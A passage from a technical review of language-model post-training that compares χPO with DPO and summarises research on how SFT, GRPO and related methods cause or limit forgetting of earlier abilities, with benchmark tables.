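Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, uses both penalties. It replaces each log(π/πref) in the DPO loss with π/πref + log(π/πref) and clips extreme differences between these terms. They prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy it might choose. The proof assumes that the network can represent the new optimum, and the best β depends on quantities that the trainer doesn't know.

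χPO improves the worst case. If the learner in the example guessed at random, the KL policy would average 0.50 and the more cautious one 0.48. Caution is also expensive when the reward is exact. On the earlier prompt that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, adding the χ² penalty at β = 0.1 lowers the target's success rate from 99.6% to 8.7%.

Later theory suggests that a KL penalty can be enough if the learner also allows for uncertainty in the reward. Ji and colleagues describe good coverage of the target policy alone as necessary and sufficient for offline KL-regularised bandits, and the pessimistic algorithms described earlier keep the ordinary KL penalty. Liu's example of a learner that relies on actions seen only once supports Huang and colleagues' concern about small β. But the results aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues measure reward alone, while the later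 papers subtract the KL penalty from it.

Precomputing the samples doesn't correct a reward model's errors on answers that people never compared. In the four-answer example, weighted SFT would avoid the error if it trained only on the answers that people had judged, A and D. But trainers usually use a reward model to score many more answers than people have labelled. In a batch of 10,000, about 50 would be the answer that the reward model wrongly scores highest, and at β = 0.1 those 50 would get about 60% of the weight.

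### Forgetting after training on GSM8K

The second side effect is forgetting, which the ICLR Blogposts article measured by testing its GSM8K-trained models on PIQA (everyday physics), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and RACE-high (reading comprehension). The first row gives the model's scores before GSM8K training, and the other rows give the change from those scores in points.

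| Method | Source of the answers | PIQA | HellaSwag | Winogrande | RACE-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 71.22 | 81.80 | 65.19 | 79.25 |
| SFT | Demonstrations | −0.87 | −1.24 | −2.05 | +5.08 |
| VAR | Demonstrations | −0.96 | −1.07 | −1.95 | +2.88 |
| GRPO | Current model | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.93 | +1.01 |
| Refit | Reference policy | −0.69 | −0.54 | −1.18 | +0.86 |
| DGO | Reference policy | −0.21 | −0.67 | −0.25 | +0.68 |

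On the three benchmarks where scores fell, every method that trained on the model's own answers lost less than both methods that trained on demonstrations. DGO's lead over GRPO is less certain because the article gives no error bars and the difference may be only a few questions. If it used the standard Winogrande set of 1,267 questions, DGO answered about three fewer correctly after training and GRPO about twelve fewer. However, SFT gained so much on reading comprehension that it has the highest average over all four benchmarks.

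### Why online training might forget less

Two 2025 papers attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They used SFT and GRPO, the latter without a KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings for each. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after mathematics training. *GFT* (2026) reports the same contrast on simple arithmetic word problems.

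Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from KL(π₀||π), where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. Much of the evidence comes from a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. They then trained it to name any digit of the same parity as the one in the picture, a task with many equally correct solutions, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, but 71% in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the 96% figure.

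If forgetting depends mainly on KL, any method that keeps KL low should limit it, not only fresh sampling. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared two on-policy methods with two offline ones. In each pair, one method learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting than the offline ones, so learning from wrong answers didn't explain the difference. But the offline methods used answers from outside sources, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of continual sampling from the benefit of using answers the model would write itself.

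Their theory suggests that one batch of samples from the starting model might be enough to keep forgetting low if the target distribution were all that mattered. They prove that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the distribution closest to that model, as measured by KL(π||π₀), among all distributions that are always correct. Filtering reference samples targets exactly this distribution, and weighted SFT at β = 0.1 with a pass/fail reward targets nearly the same one.

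### One batch against renewed batches

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). One version of SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Another used only the correct answers among five sampled per prompt from the starting model. The table shows the average drop, in points, on tasks other than the one the model was trained on.

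| Starting model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT, outside answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT, one batch of its own | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT, outside answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT, one batch of its own | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

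Training on the starting model's own answers reduced forgetting on IFEval, but not consistently elsewhere. Chen and colleagues then repeated SFT, changing only that the current model generated new answers at the start of every epoch. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way reached at least about the same accuracy as with outside answers, with little or no forgetting. This experiment best separates the two explanations, and it suggests that renewing the answers matters more than having the starting model write them.

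The KL penalty and GRPO's advantages don't seem to be the cause of its low forgetting. Without the penalty, GRPO showed a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except Llama on IFEval. REINFORCE without group advantages usually learned less than GRPO, but in most cases it also forgot little.

Renewed sampling makes the answers more varied as well as more current. A model that trains on one batch for two epochs sees every answer twice, while renewed sampling supplies new answers each time. A cleaner test would draw as many answers from the starting model as renewed sampling does and use each once. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run, and the resulting model forgot only slightly more than the one trained with GRPO. The model being trained hadn't written those answers, so continual sampling from it isn't strictly necessary. A GRPO run with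 five answers per prompt in each of two epochs also generates twice as many answers as the single batch, so variety may explain part of the benefit.

The learning rate also affects forgetting. Both small models were trained at 10⁻⁴, 20 times the rate in the DGO experiment. At 10⁻⁵, SFT on a single batch caused less forgetting but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. DGO's small loss of earlier abilities may therefore be due as much to its low learning rate and use of LoRA as to the source of its samples.

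Chen and colleagues attribute their results to the direction of the KL divergence. In a simulation, they represented old knowledge and the new task as two peaks. With a single-peaked policy, minimising forward KL preserved slightly more old knowledge than minimising reverse KL. With a two-peaked policy, minimising reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first almost intact, while minimising forward KL took some probability from the first. This may explain part of the difference, but SFT on renewed samples also caused little forgetting despite its supervised loss.

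Their results also weaken the link between KL and forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation was only 0.52. For the small Qwen model on MMLU, training on outside answers produced three times as much KL as training on the model's own batch (9.2 against 3.0) but slightly less forgetting. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that models with 1.2 billion parameters generally forgot more as KL increased during GRPO, measured by loss on earlier kinds of text, but two Qwen3 models showed no consistent relation.

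### Reducing forgetting with fixed data

The source of the answers still matters when a trainer can't generate new ones. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), a model rewrote outside answers before a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them. A reward encouraged rewrites that the Llama model might have produced itself. Removing that reward lowered the average general score from 43.2 to 39.4, but the mathematics score by only 0.4 points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that answers from a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen3 model. That second Qwen3 model outscored the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training task.

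Reweighting the samples in a stored batch probably has less effect. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, plain SFT, filtering and reward-weighted training on the same answers changed the network's weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Online GRPO changed them in a direction almost perpendicular to SFT's. The comparison with GRPO uses a single online run, and direction alone doesn't show how much a model forgets.

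Stopping earlier can also help. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), a Llama model's score on GPQA fell from 44% at its best SFT checkpoint to 32% at the end of SFT, and RL brought it back to 44%. Overall, RL after SFT rarely beat the best SFT checkpoint by much. Choosing that checkpoint requires tests outside the training task, since accuracy on the training task may still be rising.

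Online training can also benefit from stored answers. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that GRPO made models worse at some prompts from the domain they were trained on. Replaying saved successful answers reduced lasting losses of ability in mathematics and coding.

To reduce forgetting during supervised training, a trainer can mix in data similar to what the model learned from earlier and add a KL penalty towards the starting model. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this with LoRA on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced learning. With a coefficient of 0.001, the models learned as much as in ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average. The method needs no fresh samples, and with LoRA the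 penalty adds little memory use.
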